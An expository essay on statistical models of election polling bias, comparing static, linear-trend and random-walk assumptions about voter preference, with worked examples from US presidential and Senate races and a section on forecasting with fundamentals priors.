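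In Florida in 2016, support shifted towards Donald Trump late in the campaign, and the polls closest to the election were fairly accurate. With T at 10, the 95% intervals of all three models included zero. As Tierney and Volfovsky added earlier polls, the static and linear-trend models both gave increasingly strong evidence that the polls had overstated Hillary Clinton's support. The linear-trend model erred in the same direction as the static model because its line was too flat to follow the late drop in her support. The random-walk model gave most of the weight to the accurate late polls and did not strongly indicate bias.

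Tierney and Volfovsky treat the movement in the Florida polls as a real change in voter preference. A change in who answered the polls, like the one behind the apparent swings of 2012, would have looked the same. In that case, the early polls would have been biased after all.

### How often the favoured candidate changes

To show that such cases are not isolated, Tierney and Volfovsky counted the presidential contests in which the candidate whom the polls supposedly overstated changed at least once across the 60 cutoffs. This happened in 67 of 221 contests (30%) under the linear-trend model and in about 38 (17%) under the random-walk model. The count appears in the journal version of their paper, while the preprint has only maps of 2008 and 2016. In the preprint, they describe both models as usually consistent in 2016, with the random walk slightly more so. Much of the contrast on the maps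 therefore comes from 2008, which they call a very turbulent year.

The difference is large, but a change of sign is a crude measure. It counts a trivial move from +0.1 to −0.1 but misses a fall from +5 to +0.5, which should alter anyone's opinion of the polls. In the six-poll table, the static estimate rises from 0 to +1.67 without changing sign, so the static model would do as well on this test as the random walk.

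Many presidential races have a bias close enough to zero for this to matter. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues put the average absolute bias in state-level presidential polls at 1.2 points. With standard errors of around a point, as in the six-poll example, some estimates would cross zero under any model. The shortest windows may also add to the count. With T at 1 or 2, many states have one poll or none, so the estimate comes mostly from the other races and can change sign because the first local polls arrive. It would be more informative to count changes larger than a point, or cases in which the 95% interval was entirely above zero at one cutoff and entirely below it at another.

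A second test measures how much the estimates of bias vary with the cutoff. For each contest, Tierney and Volfovsky subtracted each model's smallest estimate from its largest across the 15 cutoffs from 14 to 28 days. The linear-trend model had the wider range in 75% of presidential contests and 82% of Senate contests. If the two models had been equally sensitive, each would have had the wider range about half the time. The test covers cutoffs that analysts might plausibly choose, since few would estimate a bias from the last day alone or from the last 100. The percentages don't show how much wider the range was, so a contest with ranges of 0.5 and 0.4 points counts as much as one with ranges of 4 and 1.

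### What stability can establish

If changing the cutoff day changes a model's answer about whether the polls favoured the Republican or the Democrat, at least one of the answers is wrong, which counts against the model. Stable answers are weaker evidence in a model's favour, because a model can give the same wrong answer with every cutoff.

The simplest example is an analyst who uses only the last poll before each election. The estimate never changes with the cutoff, but it is as noisy as a single poll. The random-walk model is less extreme, but it gives early polls little weight whenever preference seems to move, which explains part of its stability. In the six-poll example, the three earliest polls together have about 5% of the weight, so with γ fixed at 0.3, no plausible values for them could have moved the estimate far.

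It can also be stably wrong. Suppose again that A's support falls in a straight line from 55% on day 80 to 50% on election day, and that perfect polls record it on the same six dates. The true bias is zero:

| Cutoff day (T) | Static | Linear trend | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.73 | 0 | +0.56 |
| 40 | +1.17 | 0 | +0.64 |
| 60 | +1.69 | 0 | +0.66 |
| 80 | +2.24 | 0 | +0.67 |

The random-walk estimate barely changes between cutoffs of 20 and 80 days, but it is more than half a point too high at every cutoff. These errors are well within the model's standard error of 0.98 points, so an analyst who reported the interval would not be misled. But it would be a mistake to treat the estimate's stability as a sign of accuracy. The linear-trend estimate is both stable and accurate, because that model's assumption is true in this case.

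Tierney and Volfovsky have a good reply to part of this. Their model discounts early polls only in races where preference seems to have moved, while an analyst who shortens the window by hand discards them in every race. Their warning that the simpler models can look precise when they are wrong also held in Florida in 2016, where two of the models estimated a bias with more certainty as older polls were added.

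The reply is less effective against the straight-line example, because the polls there show that the decline was steady and the random walk doesn't use that information.

### How much the estimates differ

The models' estimates can be far apart in a single race. To measure the usual difference, Tierney and Volfovsky used regression to predict the linear-trend model's estimate of bias from the random walk's, for every contest and every cutoff from 14 to 28 days. Each extra point of bias under the random walk corresponded to an extra 1.11 to 1.13 points under the linear trend in presidential contests, and 1.25 to 1.26 points in Senate contests. Their main finding, that the linear-trend estimates are about 10% more extreme for presidential races and 25% more extreme for Senate races, comes from these slopes.

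They state the result more strongly in their abstract, where they call earlier estimates of presidential bias "too extreme by 10%". The regression doesn't establish that, because nobody knows the true bias in any of these races and the percentages only compare one model with another. The linear trend exaggerates the bias if the random walk is right, but the regression would have come out the same way if the linear trend were closer to the truth in most races and the random walk understated the bias.

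The slopes also leave out the regression's constant, which is positive. Without adjustments for state, year and cutoff, the fitted lines are:

linear-trend bias = 0.28 + 1.13 × random-walk bias (president)

linear-trend bias = 0.43 + 1.26 × random-walk bias (Senate)

| Random-walk estimate | Linear-trend estimate, president | Linear-trend estimate, Senate |
|---|---|---|
| +3 (Republican overstated) | +3.7 | +4.2 |
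| +1 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| −3 (Democrat overstated) | −3.1 | −3.3 |

The linear-trend estimates are clearly more extreme when the polls overstated the Republican. When the polls overstated the Democrat by a point, they are slightly less extreme, and at 3 points the difference in presidential races is only 0.1. The gap between the two models is therefore partly a stretch and partly a shift in one direction, and "10% more extreme" describes only the stretch. These figures are averages over all years. In their plot of individual contests with T at 21, Tierney and Volfovsky report that the linear-trend estimates were larger than the other model's for 2016 and 2020, when polls overstated the Democrats.

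The slopes are probably above 1, especially for the Senate, but their standard errors of 0.003 to 0.005 may be too small. The presidential regression has 3,186 observations from at most 221 contests. Each contest appears up to 15 times, with nearly the same polls each time, and a calculation that treats the observations as independent will overstate the slope's precision.

The differences are modest in percentage points. Correcting for an exaggeration of 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races would lower the average election-day biases estimated by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues from 1.2 to about 1.1 points and from 2.0 to about 1.6 points, respectively. The presidential change is negligible. The Senate change is worth having, but it would not alter the conclusion that polls of the same race tend to share an error.

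### The excess margin of error

The models differ most in their estimates of scatter. With T at 21, Tierney and Volfovsky found that the linear-trend model's excess margin of error for presidential polls was about two to three times the random walk's. Both models gave much more excess scatter for Senate races, where the linear-trend figure was still nearly always larger, but by less. Tierney and Volfovsky attribute the difference to changes in preference that don't follow a straight line, which cause the linear-trend model to miss some of the polls and count those misses as noise.

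That is very likely part of it. But the random walk would tend to find less excess variance even if preference had moved in a straight line, because it has somewhere else to put the scatter. Leaving sampling error aside, two polls from days s and t differ with a variance of

2τ² + |t − s|γ²

Polls from the same day differ only through τ, while polls from different days also differ through γ. The analyst can separate the two terms only by checking whether polls far apart in time disagree more than polls close together. In a state with a poll every few days, there is little evidence for this comparison, so the priors on τ and γ strongly influence the estimates. A few odd polls in the same week, all from firms with similar methods, can also look like a brief movement in preference.

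The two models' estimates of τ, the excess standard deviation, differ by a factor of two or three, but τ is small. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that state-level presidential polls had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, where random sampling alone would have produced 2.0. Since variances add, τ was roughly √(2.2² − 2.0²), or 0.9 points. Dividing τ by two or three and adding the sampling variance back gives a total standard deviation between 2.0 and 2.1 points, so for a poll of ordinary size the two models differ by less than 0.2 points. This is only a rough guide, because the elections are not quite the same and the published figures are rounded. The difference matters more for very large online polls, which have little sampling error, and for averages of many polls.

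### Where the models agree

Tierney and Volfovsky acknowledge near the end of their paper that "these different models often lead to similar conclusions". They argue for the random walk on the grounds that the answer should not depend on an arbitrary choice of window, and that a bias in plain percentage points is easier to use in forecasts or in studies of what causes polling errors.

Under the random-walk model, polls showed no consistent bias towards either party across all the state-level contests. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had found the same for an earlier period by comparing polls directly with results. For the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, however, the model's estimates imply that polls overstated the Democrats' share by about 2 points. AAPOR's simple averages of state-level polls from the last two weeks overstated the Democrats' lead by 3.3 points in 2016 and 4.0 in 2020.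 Halving these figures to convert them to the two-party share gives about 1.7 and 2.0 points.

A two-week window and an average would therefore have given an analyst much the same answer as the random-walk model about whether polls favoured the Democrats in 2016 and 2020. When results are averaged over dozens of states, errors from misjudged trends can offset each other, provided that the races did not all move the same way. These errors are not offset in a single race, and in Pennsylvania in 2008 the party that the polls seemed to have favoured depended on the choice of model and cutoff.

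## How preferences move during a campaign

The three models gave different results for Pennsylvania in 2008 because each makes a different assumption about how voter preference changes between a poll and the election. Polls from one race rarely contain enough information to test those assumptions, but polls from many campaigns can test them at least roughly. Under the static model, a June poll should predict the election result as well as an October poll. Under the linear-trend model, preference should drift at a steady rate, and under the random-walk model it should be as likely to rise as to fall.

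### The timeline method

The obvious test is to follow the polls through a single campaign and see how they move. Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, explain why this rarely works. Weeks can pass without a poll, and the change from one poll to the next usually contains far more sampling error than real movement. Their alternative is to compare elections with each other. For a given number of days before the vote, t, the analyst takes the polls from every election in the data and fits a straight line:

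result = a_t + b_t × poll + error

Fitting a new line for each day shows how the relationship between polls and results changes as elections approach.

The slope, b_t, measures how much of a lead lasts. If b is 0.8 and a is 10, a candidate with 55% in the polls can expect 10 + 0.8 × 55, or 54%, of the vote, so a 10-point lead shrinks to 8 on average. If b is 1 and a is 0, the polls need no adjustment on average, although any one of them can be far from the result.

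The fit of the line shows how predictable the result is once the analyst has made that adjustment. Wlezien and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sets of simulated elections. In the first, the slope was 0.8 and results typically fell 2 points from the line. In the second, the slope was 1 and they fell about 4 points from it. The first set was easier to predict, but only for someone who knew the line. Anyone who took its polls at face value would have been wrong by an average of 8.55 points, compared with 3.62 in the second set. (The first gap is so large because the simulated line had no intercept, so every candidate received about four-fifths of their polled share.)

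That last figure is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between poll and result with no adjustment. Wlezien and colleagues recommend it as the best single measure because it is simple and reflects both the slope and the fit. The slope and the fit are more useful separately for choosing between models of preference. If preference never changed, both would be the same on every day of the campaign. If it moved at random from the day of the poll onwards, the slope would stay at 1 and only the fit would improve as the election approached. The method is a weaker test of the linear-trend model, in which each race can drift at its own rate.

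Sampling error also pulls the slope below 1, because some candidates lead in a poll by luck. Jennings and Wlezien (2015), in *Political Parties and the Timeline of Elections*, calculate that this effect is small for US presidential elections. Results differ so much between elections that at least 98% of the variation in monthly polling averages is real, so sampling error alone would lower the slope only to about 0.98.

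Missing polls are a bigger problem. In the 45-country data that Wlezien and colleagues use, 92% of days have no poll. They fill each gap with an average of the polls on either side, giving more weight to the nearer one. If a party had 52% four days earlier and 47% one day later, the estimate is 48%. More elaborate methods, one of which required ten million regressions, produced the same pattern over time. But each estimate is based partly on a later poll, which makes early polling look slightly more informative than it was.

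### Early polls and final results

Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, collected nearly 2,000 national polls covering every US presidential election from 1952 to 2008. Polls from January had virtually no power to predict the result. The candidate ahead in the polls by mid-April won 11 of the 15 elections. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence. But the polls kept becoming more predictive, and the final ones nearly matched the vote. Voters' intentions changed only gradually over the last six months, and particular events, including debates, rarely changed them much.

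These findings rule out the static model for a whole election year. They also count against a random walk that starts in January. In that model, a candidate who leads in January keeps the whole lead on average, so a regression of results on early polls should have a slope of one. Early polls varied a good deal between elections, so if they could not predict the results, the slope must have been close to zero.

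Preferences form earlier in many other countries. Jennings and Wlezien (2016), in *The Timeline of Elections*, applied the method to more than 26,000 polls from 312 electoral cycles in 45 countries. Polls everywhere became more informative about the result as the vote approached, but even very early ones were substantially informative. Preferences settled later in presidential elections than in parliamentary ones, and they were more settled throughout where voting centres on parties instead of individual candidates. In Britain, polls begin to indicate the result years before the vote.

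How early support settles also depends on the type of party. Jennings and Wlezien (2015) examined 236 parties in 31 countries and found that support for small and old parties settled early and then stayed very stable. After they accounted for size, it made little difference whether a party campaigned on a narrow or broad set of issues. A fixed preference is therefore a much better assumption for a long-established party with 8% of the vote than for a new presidential candidate.

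Over the last 200 days of these campaigns, Wlezien and colleagues found an average slope of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 3.6 points. The polls look better on these measures than they would in a two-party race, because about 86% of the variation in the polls came from lasting differences between parties and only about 10% from changes over time. Almost any poll will put a party that usually wins 40% ahead of one that usually wins 8%. American two-party shares don't have such large, lasting gaps, so the US results are a harder test of whether early polls can predict anything.

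The US data in that work end in 2012, and preferences seem to have moved less during the presidential campaigns since 2020. Gelman (2021) notes in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* that Joe Biden stayed at about 54% of the two-party vote in the polls throughout the 2020 campaign and received 52%. The 2024 polls were similarly steady. In the 2026 House elections, however, the Democrats' lead in Pew's July poll was less than half their winning margin, so adjusting it towards a tie would have moved it further from the result.

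### Random walk or mean reversion

A lead that tends to shrink suggests that something pulls preference back. *Mean reversion* is the tendency of preference to return towards a level set by lasting causes such as partisanship and the economy. If that level is m, a simple version is

θ_next − m = ρ(θ_today − m) + random step

where ρ is the fraction of today's gap that remains tomorrow. When ρ is 1, nothing pulls preference back and the equation describes a random walk. When ρ is 0.99, 1% of the gap closes each day on average. After t days the expected gap is ρ^t times the original one, and the standard deviation of the unpredictable part is

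γ √( (1 − ρ^(2t)) / (1 − ρ²) )

For a random walk, this standard deviation is γ√t, which keeps growing. With mean reversion it levels off, because old steps fade as new ones arrive. The following table uses a daily step size of 0.3 points and a candidate who is now 5 points above the long-run level:

| Days ahead | Uncertainty, random walk | Uncertainty, ρ = 0.99 | Expected gap, random walk | Expected gap, ρ = 0.99 |
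|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 5 points | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 80 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 300 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The two assumptions are hard to tell apart over a few weeks but lead to quite different expectations over several months. The level m doesn't have to be 50%. *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns* (Kaplan, Park and Gelman, 2011) cites earlier research that found predictable trends in polls for Congress during the year before an election, with different patterns in midterm and presidential years. The growing Democratic lead of 2026 could therefore be mean reversion towards a level well above a tie, although we can't tell from one election whether it was.

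The walk of Tierney and Volfovsky runs backwards from the result, and this changes what a shrinking lead means for their model. In a single race the direction makes no difference. Across many races, however, steps that are independent of the result spread early preferences more widely than the results themselves, so large early leads shrink on average. If results have a standard deviation of 5 points and γ is 0.3, the slope is

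25 / (25 + 0.09t)

which is 0.90 a month before the vote and 0.58 at 200 days. A slope below 1 is therefore evidence against a forward walk but not against theirs.

January polls are a problem for both versions. With the same numbers, preference 300 days before the election would account for almost half of the variation in results, but Erikson and Wlezien found that polls that early accounted for almost none. A backward walk with steps of ordinary size therefore does not describe a whole election year well. Tierney and Volfovsky used only the last 100 days, where the model could fit much better.

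### Variable polls and predictable votes

Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, asked how polls could swing widely during a campaign when researchers could predict the result to within a few points months in advance. In 1988, Michael Dukakis led George Bush by 17 points at one stage and lost by 8, so his share of the two-party vote fell by about 12 points. If he had that lead 100 days before the vote, a random walk with a daily step size of 0.3 points would typically have moved by 3 points, about a quarter of his fall.

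Forecasts based on the economy and other political conditions were much more accurate than early polls in the comparison Gelman and King make in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*. In July 1984, one such forecast missed the Democratic share by 0.3 points, while the national polls missed it by an average of 5.3. In September 1988, the misses were 0.2 and 2.8 points. Polls also do not always become steadily more accurate as the election approaches. In 1992, their average miss grew from 2.8 points in early September to 5.4 in mid-October before they converged on the result.

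Gelman and King propose that voters give poorly informed answers early in a campaign and then learn which candidate suits them. By election day, they vote according to "enlightened preferences", which reflect their party, their ideology and what they have learned about the candidates. The campaign matters because it informs people, but the details of a competently run campaign have little effect if the other side has similar resources. Gelman and King found this explanation consistent with more than 67,000 interviews from 49 polls in 1988, but they accept that they could not prove it.

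One difficulty was that party and ideology might predict votes better in November because of the campaign itself. If a candidate spends the autumn talking about race, for example, race may become a better predictor of the vote than it would have been in a different campaign. In that case voters would not be returning to a level that already existed. Bafumi, Gelman and Park (2004) proposed a way to address this problem in *What Does “Do Campaigns Matter?” Mean?* and tried it on the 2000 election. Kaplan and colleagues extended it to 2004 and 2008.

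Their design takes the weights for each campaign from the previous election. For the 2000 campaign, they first used a survey of voters in 1996 to estimate how strongly party identification, ideology, race, religiosity, income and several other traits predicted the vote. They applied those 1996 weights to people interviewed in 2000, which gave each person a score, Z, for how Republican their traits were. Then they divided the interviews from April to November into 45 groups by date, with about 600 people in each, and fitted

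Pr(votes Republican) = logit⁻¹( a₀ + a₁Z )

separately to each group. The function logit⁻¹ turns a logit back into a probability. If voters settle into the same pattern at every election, a₁ should rise towards 1 as election day approaches. Nothing that happened in the 2000 campaign could have affected the 1996 weights.

The coefficient rose in all three campaigns, and so did the fit. The last two columns give a version of R² for yes-or-no outcomes:

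| Campaign | Source of the weights | a₁ in April | a₁ in November | Fit in April | Fit in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1996 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 2004 | 2000 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2008 | 2004 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The improvement in predicting individual votes was small. The scores' advantage over guessing the more popular candidate for everyone grew by 2 to 5 percentage points over a campaign. Kaplan and colleagues point out that this is often as large as the effects researchers attribute to persuasion.

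The results are good evidence that individual voters become more predictable, but weaker evidence that the overall share does. The intercept, a₀, can take a new value for each group of interviews, so if every kind of voter moved 2 points towards Barack Obama, the shift would appear in a₀ and a₁ would hardly change. Democrats and Republicans can also return to their parties in equal numbers, which makes individual voters easier to predict but leaves the overall share unchanged. The overall share could therefore follow a random walk even with a good deal of mean reversion among individuals.

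The pattern also depended heavily on party. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted Democrats, Republicans and independents separately for 2004 and 2008, the fit stayed flat in every group, including independents in 2004, except independents in 2008. Most of the overall improvement therefore came from people returning to the party they already identified with. They conclude that mean reversion describes partisans but not consistently independents, who may be the voters most likely to move the total.

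Erikson and Wlezien take a position between the two theories. If all changes in preference faded, polls would be equally informative for most of the campaign and improve only at the very end, when recent changes had not had time to fade. US polls improve over the whole year, so some changes must last. But much of the movement disappears before election day, so others must fade. In his 2016 slides *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, which share the book's title, Wlezien says that party conventions matter quite a lot and debates hardly at all, while other events have small effects that add up.

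The random-walk model uses a single daily step size, γ, for both lasting and temporary changes in preference. Suppose preference moves by 0.3 points on a typical day, but only 0.1 points of that lasts. Over 80 days, the lasting changes would typically add up to 0.9 points, while a random walk with γ at 0.3 would imply 2.7. An analyst who estimated γ from polls taken close together would therefore discount early polls too heavily.

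### The case for the random walk

In 2010 the forecaster Nate Silver wrote that in races with many polls, the most robust assumption is usually that "polling is essentially a random walk". Gelman's post *A Non-random Walk Down Campaign Street* (2012) quotes this and suggests that people have borrowed the idea from the stock market. If everyone knew that a share would be worth more next month, traders would buy it now and the price would rise at once. Nobody can profit this way from a poll that is predictably too high, because respondents are stating a preference, not betting on the winner. One reader replied that campaigns have a similar incentive, since they would immediately use any story they knew would change people's minds. That is a fair point about news the campaigns control, but it doesn't explain why a Democrat who is undecided in June usually votes for the Democrat in November.

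The better defence of the random walk is practical, since mean reversion helps only if the analyst knows the level to which preference returns. Gelman and King themselves expect forecasts based on lasting causes to fail in primaries, in races that voters hear little about, and in contests where one side has far more money. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party and often hold similar views, so there may be no stable level. The random walk doesn't require one, in a primary or a general election, and over the final three weeks it gives nearly the same expectations as slow mean reversion.

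When the result is already known, the wrong assumption does less harm still. Suppose that candidate A has 55% on day 80, that the long-run level is 50%, and that a fixed fraction of the remaining gap closes each day. Perfect polls record A's share on the six dates of the six-poll example, so the true bias is zero. With τ at 1 point and γ at 0.3, the models estimate a bias, in points, of:

| Fraction of the gap that closes each day | Static | Linear trend | Random walk |
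|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.10 | −0.15 | +0.27 |
| 3% | +1.41 | −0.60 | +0.21 |

The static model does badly in both cases. The linear-trend model is the most accurate when the gap closes slowly, because the path is almost straight, but it overshoots when the gap closes faster, as it did with the original six polls. The random walk misdescribes how preference moved in both cases, yet its error stays below 0.3 points. Mean reversion is therefore a much more serious objection to forecasting with a random walk than to judging past polls with one.

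The main problem with the linear-trend model is that it assumes preferences move in a straight line. Erikson and Wlezien's finding that intentions change gradually partly supports the model, but gradual change need not be linear. Tierney and Volfovsky found distinctly non-linear trends in the swing states of 2008 and in some presidential races in 2016.

### Changes in who answers

All this evidence comes from polls, and the apparent swings of 2012 were largely changes in who answered them. Obama led by about 4 points in mid-September, but Romney led in nine of the twelve polls from the week after the first debate, on October 3. Gelman and colleagues compared Pew's September and October polls. Obama's support fell from 51% to 46%, and the share of respondents who said they had voted for him in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%. Either the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or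 the second poll had reached more Republicans.

To find out which, Gelman and colleagues used repeated interviews with people who answered through the Xbox gaming system. They analyzed 83,283 people who had responded at least once before the debate. Because the sample was 93% male and about two-thirds of the panel was under 30, they estimated support within thousands of small groups and weighted the groups to match the 2008 electorate.

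When they adjusted only for characteristics such as age, sex and race, Obama's support fell by 6 points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in ordinary polls. When they also adjusted for the party, ideology and 2008 vote that people had reported before the debate, the fall was between 2 and 3 points and Obama never lost his lead. Only 0.5% of people switched from Obama to Romney around the debate, and 0.2% switched the other way.

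A second panel, run by the RAND Corporation, supports this explanation. RAND paid its panel members and about 80% of them responded, so the mix of respondents hardly changed from week to week. Obama's lowest two-party share in that panel was 51%, while in Pew's polls he fell from 55% to 48%. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiasm for answering polls might also reflect enthusiasm for voting, in which case the swing would have contained some information about turnout. But Democrats were responding at their usual rate again by the third debate.

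In the final weeks of 2012, the static model was therefore closer to the truth than it appeared from the published polls. The remaining change of 2 or 3 points was small, but it happened within four days. In a random-walk model with γ at 0.3, preference would typically move by only 0.6 points in that time.

These phantom swings also complicate the evidence for mean reversion. As a candidate's supporters become more and then less eager to answer polls, the candidate's poll numbers rise and fall back, just as they would if voters had changed their minds and then changed back. This may explain some of the variation that puzzled Gelman and King in 1993. Gelman reports strong evidence of the same effect in 2016.

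Gelman also thinks differences in willingness to respond and in turnout are a plausible reason for the 2-point miss in 2020. He doubts there was a late swing, because voters were so polarised and there was little notable news at the end of the campaign.

### Sudden changes

Some sudden movements in the polls are real. Eric Swalwell suspended his campaign for governor of California on April 13, 2026, after several women accused him of sexual misconduct. His support in new polls fell to the low single digits. Yet on April 28 the average published by the polling site 50+1 still had him at 11.8%, within a point of where he had been all spring. 50+1's *Making polling averages react to campaign events* (2026) explains why the average barely moved.

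The average is a random walk that runs forwards because the result is not yet known. Its steps already followed a fat-tailed Laplace distribution, which produces more very quiet days and more large jumps than a normal distribution does. But the scale of the steps is usually about 0.3 points a day, which makes the chance of moving 8.6 points in one day, from 11.8% to 3.2%, less than one in a trillion. The model also pulled each day's estimate towards a moving average that still included polls from before the scandal.

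50+1 made two changes. First, it added the date of the shock to the model. The scale of the steps is ten times larger on that day and shrinks back to normal over about two weeks. A change of at least 8.6 points on that day has a probability of about 6%, and the standard deviation of the total movement over the two weeks rises from about 1.6 points to 8. The new polls still determine the direction of the movement. Second, 50+1 calculated another moving average using only polls from after the shock. This average gets 80% of the weight and the old one gets 20%, so that one or two early polls cannot set the new level by themselves. With both changes, Swalwell's average dropped to 3.2% by April 29.

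This case is evidence against all three models in their basic forms. The static model would make polls from before April 13 look about 9 points too favourable to Swalwell, even if they were accurate. The linear-trend model would spread the collapse over the whole campaign. A random walk with normal steps and one daily step size allows even less for such a jump than the version that had failed. It would do better once the primary result is known, but the jump would still inflate γ.

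Letting the model take temporarily larger steps around shocks requires someone to decide which events count as shocks. 50+1 had resisted the change because it means compiling a list of these events for every race, past and present. A candidate leaving a primary is easy to classify, but a bad debate is harder because the polls may swing when voters' preferences have barely changed, as in 2012, and a model taking larger steps would follow the polls. 50+1 adopted the change for all its primary averages and began testing it for general elections. It had no immediate plans to use it for presidential approval or the national House vote, where polls tend to respond to events more predictably.

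## Forecasting before the result is known

Before an election, the result, v, is unknown, so the three models have to project preference from the last poll to election day. A wrong assumption about how preference moves directly affects this forecast, whereas it did little harm when the random walk could end on a known result.

Forecasters have to base their assumptions about the bias, α, on past elections, because an error shared by all the current polls cannot be detected from those polls alone. They usually assume that α follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, σ_α, about as large as past misses. This assumption widens the forecast's interval without changing its central estimate.

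### A forecast from day 40

Suppose it is day 40 of the six-poll example. Candidate A has polled 55%, 54% and 51%, and nobody knows yet that the remaining polls and the result will all be 50%. With τ at 1 point and γ at 0.3, the models forecast:

| Model | Forecast for A | Standard error | Chance that A wins | Chance if σ_α is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 53.3% | 0.6 | over 99.9% | 95% |
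| Linear trend | 47.3% | 2.2 | 11% | 18% |
| Random walk | 51.9% | 2.1 | 82% | 75% |

The static model averages the three polls, and its standard error of 1/√3 includes only the noise in those polls. The actual result was 5.8 standard errors below the forecast.

The line falls by 0.1 points a day between day 80 and day 40, and the linear-trend model assumes that it will fall at the same rate for another 40 days. That takes A from 51.3% on the fitted line to 47.3%. Its standard error is large because election day lies 60 days from the average date of the polls, while the polls themselves extend only 20 days either side of that date:

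√( 1/3 + 60²/800 ) = 2.2 points

The random-walk model predicts no further change on average, since each step is as likely to go up as down. It gives 72% of the weight to the latest poll, 21% to the one before and 7% to the earliest, so it estimates A's support at 51.9% on day 40 and forecasts the same share on election day. The day-40 estimate has a variance of 0.72 squared points, and 40 more days of possible movement add 3.6 to the variance of the election-day forecast.

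The random walk came closest here, but one invented case is not enough to rank the models. A's lead fades and then stops falling at day 40, which suits a model that predicts no further change. After the same three polls, A could have kept falling to 47%, which would have favoured the line, or recovered to 53%, which would have favoured the average. The example does show that the same polls can make A almost certain to win or a clear underdog, depending on the model.

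### Distance, bias and the chance of winning

The chance of winning depends on the size of the lead compared with everything that could still overturn it. If there are enough polls for their noise to be negligible, and they put a candidate at share x with t days left, then

chance of winning = Φ( (x − 50) / √(tγ² + σ_α²) )

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. For a candidate at 52%, with γ at 0.3 points, the chances are:

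| Days left | Preference known to be 52% | Polls at 52%, σ_α = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 85% | 77% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 84% |

At 100 days, possible movement has a standard deviation of 3 points, and allowing for polling bias changes the candidate's chance of winning only slightly. At 10 days, the standard deviation of movement is 0.9 points, and bias accounts for four-fifths of the variance. A forecaster who ignored bias would give the opponent a 2% chance instead of 18%. Further polling cannot raise the candidate's chance above 84%, because a bias of 2 points against the candidate would be only one standard deviation from zero. State polls overstated the Democrats' share by roughly 2 points in 2016 and 2020.

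The early figures are sensitive to γ. Linzer estimated that 98% of daily changes in state-level preference in 2008 were smaller than half a point, which would correspond to a γ of about 0.2. With that γ and no bias, the chance at 100 days would be 84% instead of 75%. His estimates are smoothed, though, so actual daily changes may have been larger.

### A prior on the result and a walk back from it

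The random-walk forecast from day 40 uses only polls, although a forecaster usually knows other things about an election, such as the state of the economy and how the same places voted last time. The backward random walk adds this information in three steps:

1. Before looking at any polls, the forecaster gives the result a prior, v ~ N(m, s²). The mean m typically comes from a regression of past results on economic growth, the president's approval rating and similar predictors, which forecasters call the *fundamentals*.
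2. Starting from this uncertain result, preference takes a random step for each day back towards the present. On day t, before any polls, it has a mean of m and a variance of s² + tγ².
3. The polls update preference on the days they took place. Because the walk connects each day to the next, they also update every other day, including election day.

With normal distributions, the outcome is a weighted average. If the polls alone would forecast x with a variance of V, counting noise, future movement and bias, then

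forecast = m + w(x − m), where w = s² / (s² + V)

In the day-40 example, x is 51.9% and V is 4.3 squared points. If the fundamentals suggest 49%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the polls get 68% of the weight and the forecast is 51.0%. If σ_α is 2 points, V rises to 8.3, the polls' weight falls to 52%, and the forecast is 50.5%, with a 60% chance that A wins.

The formula also brings in mean reversion, for the same reason that large early leads shrink on average in any backward walk: a candidate who polls above m can expect to keep only a fraction w of the difference. The expected path after the last poll is a straight line from the current estimate of preference to the forecast. With s at 3 points, γ at 0.3 and negligible poll noise, the fraction kept is:

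| Days left | No bias | σ_α = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 29% |
| 100 | 50% | 41% |
| 40 | 71% | 54% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |
| 0 | 100% | 69% |

If the polls might share a bias, the fundamentals keep almost a third of the weight even on election day. This is reasonable, since a candidate who polls far above what the fundamentals suggest is more likely than others to have polls that are too favourable.

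When s is very large, the fundamentals have no influence and the model gives the plain random-walk forecast of 51.9%. Setting s to zero and m to the actual result gives the model for judging past polls, as Linzer points out.

Stoetzer, Neunhoeffer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Forecasting Elections in Multiparty Systems* that the main advantage of running the random walk backwards in a forecast is that the prior is placed on voter preference on election day, which is what the fundamentals predict.

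### From one known result to fifty unknown ones

Jackman's 2005 model of the Australian election needed the election result, so it could not produce forecasts. It could still help with them indirectly, because a polling firm's estimated bias in one election is a possible guess at its bias in the next. Strauss's 2007 Princeton working paper, *Florida or Ohio?*, used what he called reverse random walks to forecast US presidential results by state. Later papers credit him with the backward approach.

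Linzer developed it into a model that could take in every state poll as it appeared. For state i on day j he split preference, on the logit scale, into two parts:

logit(π_ij) = β_ij + δ_j

The election-day prior for the state part, β, is centred on that state's fundamentals forecast. The national part, δ, moves all the states together and must be zero on election day. Both follow random walks backwards from the election. The model can therefore use movements in other states to fill the gaps in a state with few polls, as it did for Indiana, which had only six between May and August 2008.

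For the fundamentals, Linzer used a model by the political scientist Alan Abramowitz, which predicts the national vote from economic growth, presidential approval and how long the president's party has held office. An early version, available up to six months ahead, predicted 56.8% of the two-party vote for Barack Obama. A later one, available ten weeks ahead, predicted 54.3%, and he received 53.7%. Linzer forecast each state's vote by adding the predicted national gain to John Kerry's 2004 share there and adjusting for the candidates' home states. The priors were loose; in a close state, their standard deviations were equivalent to about 8 points for the early forecast and 5.6 for the later one.

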